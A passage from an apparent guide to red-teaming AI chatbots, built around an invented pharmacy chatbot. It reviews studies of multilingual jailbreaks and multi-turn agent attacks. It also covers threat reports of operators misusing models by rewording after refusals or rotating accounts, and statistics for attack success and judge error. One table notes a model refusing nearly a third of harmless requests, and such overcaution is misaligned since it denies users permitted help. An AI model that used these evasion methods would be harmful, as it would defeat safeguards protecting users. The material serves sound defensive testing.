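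Reading the answers also revealed problems that don't show up in the totals. A model asked in English about a neighbour who makes unlicensed guns advised avoiding and reporting him, but in Farsi it suggested talking to him directly. When the prompts were in Cantonese, one model answered half of them in English and 42% in Mandarin, so its "Cantonese" results mostly measure its answers in other languages. One Cantonese prompt asked about copying *The Waste Land*, but the annotators applied Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired. In French, a model passed a test because it misread the coded question it was not supposed to answer.

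Each result in the exercise comes from a single run, and most languages had few annotators. The institutes held another joint exercise in July 2025, this time on agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that its tests for fraud and data leaks covered nine languages and used two models as judges. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with the judges. As of November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) had found no later joint exercise.

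### What native speakers add

A translated attack can fail because the model refuses it or because the translation is bad. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, investigated this in English and four African languages. They first used machine translations of single harmful requests, but these attacks rarely worked. The success rate exceeded 10% only for DeepSeek's model, in isiZulu and Kiswahili.

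They then machine-translated conversations in which people had already jailbroken a model in English and sent them to seven models, one message at a time. Native speakers received the translated opening of the same conversations, with the first five English messages as a guide. They corrected the opening and continued the conversation with three of the models, adapting to each reply.

| Language | Speakers | Harmful replies, fixed prompts | Harmful replies, native speakers | Difference in points |
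|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 72.73% | 88.05% | 15.32 |
| Afrikaans | 3 | 69.35% | 89.39% | 20.04 |
| Kiswahili | 1 | 62.34% | 63.33% | 0.99 |
| isiZulu | 3 | 49.09% | 61.74% | 12.65 |
| isiXhosa | 3 | 45.71% | 58.02% | 12.31 |

Overall, Marx and Dunaiski report harmful replies 75.82% of the time with native speakers and 59.84% with the fixed prompts, though their conclusion gives slightly different totals. The 59.84% is the plain average of the five languages. The same average for the native speakers is 72.1%, so the published 75.82% probably gives more weight to languages with more conversations, such as Afrikaans. When both figures are plain averages, the native speakers' advantage is about 12 percentage points instead of 16.

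Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in these languages. The English result makes this doubtful, because English needed no translation and the rate still rose by 15 points, more than in isiXhosa or isiZulu. Speakers, unlike the fixed prompts, could change course when the model resisted, and this may explain much of the gain in the other languages too. Translation clearly mattered to some extent, since the models gave more irrelevant replies to the machine-translated isiXhosa and isiZulu prompts. Separating the two effects would require a test in which speakers correct the translations but don't adapt the prompts to the model's replies.

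The difference between individual speakers was larger than the average gain. In isiZulu, one speaker succeeded in 29% of conversations and another in 79%. Kiswahili showed practically no difference from English, but it had only one speaker, so the result may reflect that person's approach more than the language. The speakers also decided for themselves when a reply was harmful. Because every conversation had already worked once in English, the comparison may make safeguards in English look weaker than they are.

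This is still a good reason for a red team to hire native speakers, and at least two or three per language. If the pharmacy hires one Urdu speaker who finds nothing, it can't tell whether the chatbot is safe in Urdu or the tester gives up easily.

### When English is the weak language

In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested agents in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. An automated attacker divided each of 44 illegal tasks into innocent-looking steps and led the agent through them. It could try up to ten strategies of ten turns each. For each language, the researchers estimated the chance that a strategy would succeed after the earlier ones had failed, and divided it by the same chance in English.

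A ratio above 1 means that the model is easier to attack in that language than in English. Gemini 3 Flash was clearly easier to attack in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.08 for Urdu. Qwen3-Next was harder to attack in Hindi and Telugu (0.44 to 0.74 for Telugu), mostly because it used its tools badly in those languages and didn't achieve what the attacker wanted. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language, but its interval for Hindi was 0.98 to 1.95, so attacks in Hindi could still be almost twice as likely to succeed as in English. The study found five clear differences in 18 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about one.

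Poor judging probably doesn't explain the lack of a consistent rise, because people checked samples of the judges' verdicts in all seven languages and mostly agreed with them. General weakness in these languages is also an unlikely explanation, since the agents did about equally well on harmless tasks in each one. The attacker was a language model, so it may still have been less persuasive in Telugu than a native speaker would be.

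Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared open models in up to 60 languages. They replaced the harmful phrases in English requests with blanks, translated the rest, and filled the blanks in the new language with either general terms or references to local people, groups and places. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model answered unsafely on one of their two test sets, and the share of similar but harmless requests it refused.

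| Model | Original English | Translated | With local details | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

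Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS have low failure rates in every language, Olmo and the two Apertus models get worse after translation, and Llama does worst in English. A test only in English would have ranked Olmo level with GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS's rate is low partly because it refuses nearly a third of the harmless requests. That figure is probably too high, because speakers who checked a sample agreed that a "harmless" request was harmless only 65% of the time. Gemma did better after translation here but worse on the other test set (0.8% in English and 3.2% translated), so whether a model improves or worsens after translation can depend on the questions.

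*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), a larger study of commercial models, also found no simple rule for which languages leave models more vulnerable. It covers 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages, and 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

### Model, task, turns or judge

Differences between models explain part of the disagreement between these studies. Neuwinger and colleagues gave every model requests from the same set and used one judge, yet translation raised Olmo's failure rate and lowered Llama's. But the studies disagree even for Llama. Anyanwu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B, and it gave harmful replies more often in translation, to 31% of requests in both Yoruba and Pidgin compared with 16% in English. The two studies used different requests, and one used a model as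 the judge while the other used native speakers. Neuwinger and colleagues also average over dozens of languages, and Llama may do worse in Yoruba than in most of them.

Talokar and colleagues contrast their agents with chatbots, which studies from 2023 and 2024 found easier to attack in low-resource languages. But recent chatbot results are also mixed, so the difference may have more to do with newer models than with agents. To settle this, someone would have to test the same current model as both a chatbot and an agent, in the same languages.

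Longer conversations seem to make attacks more successful in every language, including English. In Marx and Dunaiski's tests, most single requests failed but most conversations worked. Longer conversations don't necessarily widen the gap between languages, since Talokar and colleagues also used them and found no consistent gap.

The choice of judge alone can make a large difference. Llama-3.1-8B refused nothing in Yoruba in either study, yet the reported figures are 100% and 11%, mainly because one study measured whether the model refused and the other whether the answer was harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues counted unsafe answers, which is the better measure, but their figures for harmful requests don't show whether a model answered safely or misunderstood the request.

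Filters can add a gap between languages even when the model has none. When Talokar and colleagues tried several defences on Qwen3-Next, OpenAI's moderation service reduced the completion of harmful tasks by 12.5% in English but only 2.4% in Telugu, while a written safety instruction reduced it by 38.9% in English and 36.7% in Telugu. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, so that a team can tell which one failed. The pharmacy can do this by running its Urdu tests with the chatbot's filter on and then off.

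A team therefore has to test its own product in its users' languages, because it can no longer safely assume that a model gets weaker as a language gets rarer, or that a model that does well in English will do well in other languages.

### Choosing the languages

The pharmacy can't test everything in every language, so it should weigh how many customers use a language, how much harm a wrong answer could do and whether the product has known weaknesses there. A rarely used language may deserve more attention than its share of conversations suggests if its speakers have no other way to ask a pharmacist. The Frontier Model Forum also considers the variety of scripts and language families, and whether people who might misuse a model are active in a region. It suggests dividing languages into tiers, as in this invented plan for the pharmacy:

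| Languages | Tests |
|---|---|
| English, Polish, and Urdu in both Arabic and Latin letters | The weekly run and expert campaigns with pharmacists who speak the language |
| Yoruba, Romanian and Bengali | The regression suite and everyday questions, after each new model |
| All others, and mixtures with English | Thirty dangerous questions, after each new model |

Attacks should cover more languages than ordinary questions do, because an attacker can pick any language the model reads. The teenager who claims to be a nurse could translate his request into a language that none of the pharmacy chain's customers speaks. For languages in the last row, the chain may decide that the chatbot should offer the number of an interpreting service instead of giving doses.

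### Translating tests or writing new ones

Translated tests allow a fair comparison, because the same parent asks about the same syrup in every language. But they also keep the assumptions of the English originals. A Polish parent may name a brand that isn't sold in the country or describe a home remedy that no English test mentions. Local writers can include such details and base tests on false claims that circulate in their community about medicines.

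Neuwinger and colleagues found that adding local details usually made attacks slightly less successful. But when they kept the wording fixed, fewer than half of the harmful behaviours they drew out appeared with both the local and general versions. The local versions were still useful because they exposed different failures. The pharmacy should therefore translate its regression suite to compare results across languages, and ask local pharmacists to write new conversations to find other failures.

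Someone has to check the translations before the tests run. A program can translate them back into English and flag those whose meaning has changed, but it may miss translations that are correct but that no one would actually say. Vij and colleagues' Farsi prompts, for example, used formal language, while real users may chat informally. A better check is to show the translation to a second speaker who hasn't seen the English, and ask her what the customer wants and how she would have put it. If she can't tell that the child has already had one dose, a wrong answer from the chatbot isn't evidence of a fault in the chatbot.

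Translators working on dangerous subjects need expertise and clearance as well as fluency. The Frontier Model Forum wants people who know both the language and the field, and warns that prompts about weapons can leak if they are sent through translation services. The pharmacy has an easier task but should still use an Urdu-speaking pharmacist, because a good translator may not know that two brand names refer to the same drug.

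### Validating the judge in each language

A judge that works in English needs a fresh test in every other language. Suppose an Urdu-speaking pharmacist grades 100 conversations before seeing the judge's verdicts. She fails ten. The judge fails four of those ten and one that she passed. The two agree on 93% of the conversations, but the judge has missed six of the ten failures. The team should therefore report missed failures and false alarms separately for each language. It also needs these figures to correct the failure rate for the judge's errors.

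Ten failures are too few for a reliable estimate. The team can add more by having the pharmacist deliberately write wrong answers, including some that begin with a warning and then give the wrong dose, and some that end with a polite refusal. Vij and colleagues recommend trying different judge models and writing the judge's instructions in different languages. The team can also compare a judge that reads the Urdu directly with one that reads an English translation. The translation is easier to grade, but translating may remove the chatbot's mistakes. If neither judge is good enough, people have to grade the Urdu conversations, and the team can grade fewer of them.

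### Keeping the results apart

An average over languages can hide a serious failure in one of them. In principle, an average failure rate of 0.4% over 59 languages could mean nearly 24% in one language and zero in the rest. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore publish results for each language as well as averages. The Frontier Model Forum asks for separate results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm and by method of attack, and for how often the graders disagreed.

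For each language, the pharmacy's report should include the number of conversations, harmful answers, useless answers, needless refusals and replies in the wrong language, and who graded them. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found that models' responses were less certain in low-resource languages, so the team should run each test several times, especially in those languages.

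Suppose the chatbot fails in 24 of 400 conversations in English and 12 of 50 in Urdu. The combined failure rate is 8%, only slightly above the English rate of 6%, but the Urdu rate is 24%. If the rates are reported separately, the chief pharmacist can stop the chatbot from giving doses in Urdu right away and leave the English service running.

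## Turning reports of real abuse into tests

The pharmacy's Urdu tests, like its English ones, cover only dangers that somebody on the team has thought of. Swindlers, propagandists and desperate customers think of others, which the team learns about through threat intelligence. The team needs several sources of this intelligence because each one misses a different kind of abuse.

| Source | What a red team can learn | What it misses |
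|---|---|---|
| Accounts that a provider has banned | The actual requests, the model's answers and what the user tried next | People nobody caught, and work done with other companies' models |
| Public threat reports | A selection of those cases, with some background | Ordinary misuse, and usually the exact requests |
| Forums where people trade methods | New techniques, sometimes before any report describes them | Private groups, and whether a method works as advertised |
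| Fact-checkers | False claims in circulation, in the local language | Claims in private chats, and often whether AI played any part |
| Incident databases | Harm that became public, including accidents | Harm that no victim or journalist described |
| Users and bug-bounty hunters | Failures of the team's own product | Failures that users don't notice or that earn no reward |

Providers have the most detailed evidence of abuse. Anthropic used automated safeguards and its own investigators to find 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But a provider sees only what people do with its own models. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting a fake Israeli think tank. They had used ChatGPT to write posts that sent readers to the think tank's website, but the articles there did not come from OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's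 *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled, 34 were copies of real academics' work.

Methods traded on forums also need checking, because the people who post them may not know which model they tested. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes fraudulent resellers who offered cheap access to Claude, Anthropic's model, but secretly passed their customers' requests to another model. A customer who posted a jailbreak "for Claude" would have tested it on that other model.

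Bug bounties can bring in far more people than a company could hire. Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports from 562 researchers in 64 countries in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. Those figures cover all kinds of software, so they don't show how many AI failures the researchers found. A company also has to protect the reports it receives. Anthropic describes a criminal who apparently searched bounty submissions for information about his targets. He also claimed to have collected bounties from two companies he had broken into and extorted.

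The pharmacy can start with a button under each answer that lets customers report a mistake. A parent who believes a wrong dose is correct won't press it, so the pharmacy still needs the weekly sample of conversations.

### Why one language is not enough

In May 2026, a fake recording spread in Bolivia during protests against the government. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied it, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian account of OpenAI's October 2026 threat report. OpenAI linked the recording to a Russian operation. A red team that relied on English-language threat reports might have waited until October to start writing tests, but could have started in May by reading Bolivian news.

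Some campaigns also move from one language to another as they spread. The same Russian operators said they had used forged letters from a Peruvian education authority to persuade schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a Polish outlet picked it up. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI descubrió a rusos e iraníes usando ChatGPT para campañas de influencia* reports that a Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. Someone who read only the Polish coverage would have learned about a real school event but not about the forged letters that led to it.

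*Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025) compared false claims from India and the United States and found no overlap between the people named most often in each country. Within a country, the names overlapped strongly even when the claims were in different languages. A team therefore needs sources from each place as well as in each language, and translating a list of English search terms isn't enough. English-language Indian sources are a reasonable start for someone who can't yet read Hindi.

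### What the operators asked for

One person in northern Bangladesh used Claude to mass-produce fake news in Bengali. According to Anthropic, a program requested batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 descriptions of images, which other software could turn into videos. The operator wanted the stories "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers with limited literacy. The program produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories in favour of the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. The operator rotated through 29 accounts to avoid detection.

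In another case, a Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. The operator had Claude draft messages in the regional dialect, translate the replies, and act as an Arabic-speaking expert to check whether the messages were convincing. Claude declined several requests, including some for large numbers of fake personas.

The Russian operation in Latin America mostly asked ChatGPT for progress reports for the operators' superiors. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* adds that the operators asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them.

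The reports give much less detail about what the companies changed. CNA reports that OpenAI banned the accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts in all nine of its influence cases, including the Bengali one, and mentions new detections in five. It does not mention a test of whether Claude now refuses the requests in any of the nine cases. For surveillance cases such as the one in Syria, it says only that it improved its detection of the operators' methods. After analysing the 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, it updated the classifiers built into Claude and expanded its detection of risky behaviour.

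Google's statements are similarly general and include no test that an outsider could repeat. In February, Google (2026) said it had strengthened its security controls and its Gemini models against misuse. In May, it listed classifiers, protections inside the model and disabling accounts as its defences.

Providers often respond to abuse with detection because individual requests can look harmless. An operator in Kenya asked Claude for batches of 50 political tweets that would look like spontaneous opinions, and used the same template to advertise shops. Many of the requests would have looked like ordinary marketing, and a model that refused them all would be useless to honest customers. The pattern across many sessions was more suspicious than any single request. A red team can create accounts that repeat this pattern and check whether the monitoring flags them. Testing only whether the model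 refuses one request for a tweet would leave the monitoring, the more important safeguard here, untested.

### From a report to a stored test

Suppose an Urdu-speaking pharmacist forwards a leaflet from a parents' group chat. According to the leaflet, which carries a pharmacy chain's name, the chain's pharmacists recommend certain herbal drops instead of antibiotics for children's ear infections. The sender says the chain's chatbot wrote it. The case and its numbers are invented, but the steps would suit most reports.

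1. The team checks the report. It finds the leaflet in two other groups but no matching conversation in the chatbot's logs. The seller may have used another model or written the leaflet himself. The team records the chatbot's role as unconfirmed and continues, because the next seller might try the chatbot.
2. It separates the goal from the method. The seller's goal is a text in the chain's name that replaces a medicine with his product, and a likely method is to pose as a branch employee who needs a leaflet.
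3. It removes personal data. The test doesn't need the seller's telephone number, the parents' names or the photograph of somebody's child, and an invented brand can replace the real one.
4. It writes 30 variants that change the product, the illness, the pretext, the language and the alphabet. It adds ten similar requests that the chatbot should fulfil, such as one for an accurate leaflet about ear infections.
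5. It runs all 40 five times on the current chatbot, with the filter and tools that customers get.
6. It assigns a severity. A child who misses a necessary antibiotic could become seriously ill, so the pharmacist rates a convincing leaflet as a severe failure even if few people would ask for one.
7. It stores what fails. Six variants succeed at least once and enter the regression suite, together with the date and origin of the report, so that somebody can later judge whether the threat still exists.

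Threat reports can improve the second step by describing what people did after a refusal. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to help score a radio station's staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude objected to the political criteria, he gave them neutral names and kept the scoring. After Claude refused a request from an operator in Malaysia, the operator negotiated milder wording to get closer to the same result. The pharmacy's variants should therefore include a seller who, after a refusal, removes the word "recommend" and asks for a leaflet that only "compares" the drops with antibiotics.

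### Anecdoctoring

Cuevas and colleagues automated much of this process for disinformation. They collected 9,815 fact-checks from 2022 to 2024, excluding claims the fact-checkers had found true. Of these, 3,337 in English and 3,199 in Hindi came from India, and 2,633 in English and 646 in Spanish came from the United States.

A program converted each claim into a list of numbers that represented its meaning, then grouped claims with similar numbers into clusters. It did this separately for each combination of language and country and dropped isolated claims, which left 501 clusters. One cluster contained 20 American claims that linked celebrities' deaths to the covid vaccine.

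GPT-4o then drew a "knowledge graph" of each cluster, a map of the people, places, organisations and products in the claims and the connections between them. In the vaccine example, the vaccine is in the middle, connected to each celebrity. GPT-4o was instructed to leave out the fact-checkers' verdicts, because an attacker that copied them might ask for a correction instead of a falsehood. It then used each map to write a request for a misleading tweet in the cluster's language. A judge model checked that the request was harmful, and a researcher who knew the language and the country reviewed it.

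Four models from 2024 received the requests. The judge, also GPT-4o, scored their answers from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success. A 4 meant the answer probably broke the developer's policy, so the successes include some fairly mild tweets.

| Target | English, US | Spanish, US | English, India | Hindi, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.4% | 97.3% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
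| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.6% | 55.4% | 85.5% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.4% | 17.6% | 36.1% | 39.3% |

Hindi had the highest success rate on every model and Spanish the lowest on three of the four, but the rate varied more by model than by language.

To measure what the clusters and maps contributed, Cuevas and colleagues also tested two simpler attackers, one given a single random claim and the other given all the claims in a cluster but no map. The average success rate across the four models was 60.1% with a single claim, 68.5% with a cluster and 74.0% with a map. The paper reports these gains as 14% and 9%, which are relative increases. The absolute gains were 8.4 and 5.5 percentage points.

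The map's benefit also varied by language and by the model under attack. Compared with the cluster alone, the map added about 12 points in Hindi, 6 or 7 in Indian English and 4 in Spanish, and made almost no difference in American English. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the hardest model to attack, single random claims worked better (39.5%) than maps (30.6%). A team that works only in American English might therefore skip the map, unless its testers want it to help them understand the claims, since they can read a map of 20 claims faster than 20 articles.

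Changing the format could matter more than changing the method. When the attacker asked Llama 3.1 8B for a news headline instead of a tweet, the success rate rose from 39.3% to 71.7% in Hindi but fell from 29.4% to 7.3% in American English. Testing only tweets would have missed most of the gap between the two languages, so the pharmacy should vary the kind of text it asks for as well as the claim.

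Four of the researchers checked the judge on 200 answers and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.96 for the American answers and 0.65 for the Indian ones, where one reviewer was much stricter than the other. The scores are probably good enough to show that the GPT models complied most of the time, but small differences between India and the United States could come from the graders.

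GPT-4o also wrote the attacks, judged the answers and served as one of the targets. Cuevas and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the attacks' success rate against it, because the attacks had already got past its safeguards once. But they found fairly similar rates when a Llama model wrote the attacks. They also note that some clusters, such as those about pyramids and aliens, could do little harm. A red team therefore still has to assign severity before treating a high success rate as urgent.

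### Do these tests find more than generic ones?

There is little evidence that real claims expose more failures than a generic request for disinformation about vaccines or elections. *Anecdoctoring* reports high success rates, but all of its attackers started from real claims, so a generic request might have worked just as often on the same models.

There is better evidence that testing with local material reveals different failures. Models refused different subjects in India and the United States, even where the overall success rates were similar. Public health caused the most refusals in both countries, but models also tended to refuse claims about religious conflict in India and some claims about foreign wars and public figures in the United States. Results from the localised requests of Neuwinger and colleagues also suggest this, although the local details in those requests did not come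 from reports of abuse.

The pharmacy could run the missing comparison itself by giving the automated attacker 100 conversations based on recent reports and 100 based on its usual topics, then having a pharmacist grade them without knowing which were which. Suppose the conversations based on reports reveal five causes of failure, the others reveal seven, and three appear in both. Testing from the reports would then have added two causes that the team would otherwise have missed. Whether those two justify the extra work depends on how dangerous they are.

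### Finding people who know the region

A team can learn from a fact-check that a rumour exists, but may need somebody from the area to explain why people believe it. Microsoft set up its External Red Team Alliance in July 2026 partly to get such knowledge. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company has funded 18 university labs on six continents through the alliance and is building a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and kinds of attack who can join its red-teaming operations.

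The gifts come without conditions, so the labs can study what they like and don't have to produce tests for Microsoft. That protects their independence but makes the gifts an uncertain way to fill a particular gap. The sums also seem modest. A group that studies the long-term risks of highly capable models received $25,000 (NYU, 2026). *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington lab received the same amount. If all 18 gifts were that size, they would total $450,000, about 2% of what Microsoft paid in bug bounties in a year.

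The network of specialists is more likely to produce regional tests. Microsoft's announcement gives no results from the network, so it is too early to say whether the specialists find failures that the company's own team would miss. To judge the network, outsiders would need to know how many specialists take part, which languages they cover and how many of their findings led to a fix.

A pharmacy chain can do something similar without a global alliance. It could pay a few community pharmacists and health visitors for an hour a month to pass on the rumours they hear, without names, and explain them to the testers. They should serve different communities, because a Polish-speaking health visitor in one city may never hear what Polish parents believe in another.

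### Abuse that nobody reports

Threat reports describe only the detected abuse that providers choose to publish. Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. A team that allocated tests in proportion to published cases would prepare for spies and professional propagandists but neglect more common and clumsier misuse.

Commercial interests may also influence which cases a company reports. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that Chinese accounts had tried to stir up American anger about the energy costs of data centres. The posts attracted no measurable engagement outside the operators' network. Clubic's *Des messages anti-IA générés avec ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI is investing billions in American data centres and so has a direct stake in that debate. OpenAI may have described the operation accurately, but outsiders can't see which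 other cases it left out.

Companies that sell threat intelligence also benefit when threats look serious. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, draws on misuse of Gemini and on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, a Google subsidiary. The report's web page also advertises demonstrations of Google's threat-intelligence product. The evidence may still be right, but a buyer has reason to ask how many of a vendor's warnings led to a test that the buyer's own system failed.

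Even if a model passes a test based on a report of abuse, the reported campaign might have gone ahead without the model's help. A Chinese official asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, Japan's incoming prime minister, partly by stirring up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but hashtags attacking her and the tariffs later appeared on a forum for Japanese graphic artists, according to Lyngaas (2026), in *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT*. The official may have used another tool or none at all.

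A team can make a rough estimate of how much abuse it is missing if it has two separate sources. If the first finds a cases, the second finds b and c cases appear in both, the estimated total is:

N = a × b / c

Suppose the pharmacy's log monitoring finds 20 cases of misuse in a year, customers and pharmacists report 15, and five cases appear in both sources. The estimated total is 60. The two sources found 30 different cases between them, so about 30 more went unnoticed. The formula assumes that appearing in one source doesn't change a case's chance of appearing in the other. In practice, conspicuous cases tend to appear in both, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate is also very uncertain because only five cases overlap. If seven had overlapped instead, it would have been about 43.

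## Grading results and telling change from noise

The pharmacy's chatbot failed an estimated 4% of its test conversations in October and 6% in November. The chatbot may have become less safe, the attacker may have had more tries at each goal, somebody may have edited the judge's instructions, or the rise may be due to chance. The chief pharmacist needs to know which of these happened before she decides whether to withdraw the new version.

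### What the rate depends on

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must measure its own quantity accurately. A medical trial would break the first condition if it compared three-year survival on the old drug with two-year survival on the new one, and adding more patients wouldn't fix the problem. A red team can make the same mistake without noticing, because at least five things affect the rate even when the chatbot stays the same.

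| What has to stay the same | A change that could raise the rate for an unchanged chatbot |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The attacker asks more about drug interactions, where the chatbot is weak |
| Number of tries | The attacker gets ten tries at each goal instead of one |
| Settings | The provider raises the temperature, which makes the model's answers more varied |
| Definition of failure | A missing warning now counts as well as a wrong dose |
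| Judge | A new judge model flags more of the safe answers |

Poorly chosen prompts alone can make a jailbreak success rate meaningless. Chu and colleagues reported in 2024 that jailbreaks on political activities succeeded over 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI prohibited such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts in that category and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The models may therefore have been answering acceptable questions.

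These conditions matter only if the team is comparing rates. If the chatbot recommends a double dose for a baby in even one conversation, that is reason enough to fix the chatbot, however the team found the conversation.

### The effect of repeated tries

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in K tries is:

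1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and a 63% chance in 100 tries.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared two ways of attacking the model Llama 2 without accounting for how many tries each one got. Their own method got 392 responses per request (eight under each of 49 settings) and kept the most promising, while the older method got one. Theirs succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and the older one on 31%. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. We therefore can't tell from the two success rates which method is better.

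Chouldechova and colleagues then sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies did not use identical judges, and the harmless requests on the list probably raised all of these figures. Still, a red team that uses a sophisticated attacker should check that it works better than sending the plain request the same number of times.

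The formula describes a single attack, so applying it to an average can mislead. Suppose two chatbots both fail 1% of the time on a single try. In the first, every attack has a 1% chance of working, so after 100 tries each, about 63% of the attacks will have worked at least once. In the second, one attack in a hundred always works and the rest never do, so the figure is still 1% after 100 tries. The second chatbot has one flaw that anyone who learns of it can exploit every time. Freenor and colleagues recommend repeating each attack and reporting how success rates vary across attacks, because attackers with limited time care about how easily they can find one that works.

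Changing a model's settings can alter this spread without affecting the average. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature, the single-try success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest values. But the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose, because some requests that had almost no chance of success now had a small one.

The pharmacy should match the number of tries to the person it is worried about. A parent with a feverish child asks once or twice. The teenager who claims to be a nurse can try all evening, so for him the team should report success within, say, 50 tries. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* notes that the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 gives success rates over campaigns of 200 attempts, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 takes a different approach. A buyer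 therefore can't rank the two models by comparing those figures.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 100 of them, or 1%, are real failures. The judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, so it flags 90 real failures and 495 safe answers. The reported failure rate is 5.85%, and only about 15% of the flags are real. If the true rate then doubles to 2%, the reported rate rises only to 6.7%, and the team may dismiss the increase as noise.

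With this judge, the reported rate is too high whenever the true rate is below a third. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that medicine uses for imperfect screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for failure rates:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

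Here s is the share of real failures the judge catches, and f is the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. In the example, (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%.

The team estimates s and f from a sample that people have also graded, and errors in these estimates carry over into the corrected failure rate. If the judge wrongly flagged 5 of 100 safe answers, the true f could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. At 2%, the corrected failure rate would be 4.4% instead of 1%, and above 5.85%, it would be negative. Running the judge on another million conversations would not reduce this uncertainty. When failures are rare, people should therefore spend most of their grading time on safe answers, to estimate f more precisely. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten answers of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

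The correction becomes unreliable when s and f are close together. With a judge that catches 30% of failures and wrongly flags 20% of safe answers, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. If s equals f, the judge's verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero. Lee and colleagues set negative results to zero, but a negative result usually means that the reported rate was low by chance or the estimate of f was too high, not that the chatbot never fails.

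A team may also apply old values of s and f to a new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this works only if the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate on both models' answers. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and a judge grades 80% of each system's answers correctly. The reported failure rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more failures in the first system and raises more false alarms in the second.

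The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked two Claude models in a 2024 study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite. When fixed rules graded the answers, the attack success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT graded them, the rates were 64% and 36%. The pharmacy should therefore check its judge in every language, and again after every new model.

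A small team can avoid much of this by having a pharmacist read every flag, as the pharmacy already does. Her review removes the false alarms, so she only has to correct for failures that the judge missed. In the example, she would confirm 90 failures in 10,000 answers, or 0.9%, and dividing by s to account for the missed failures gives 1%. Reading all 585 flags at three minutes each would take her about 29 hours.

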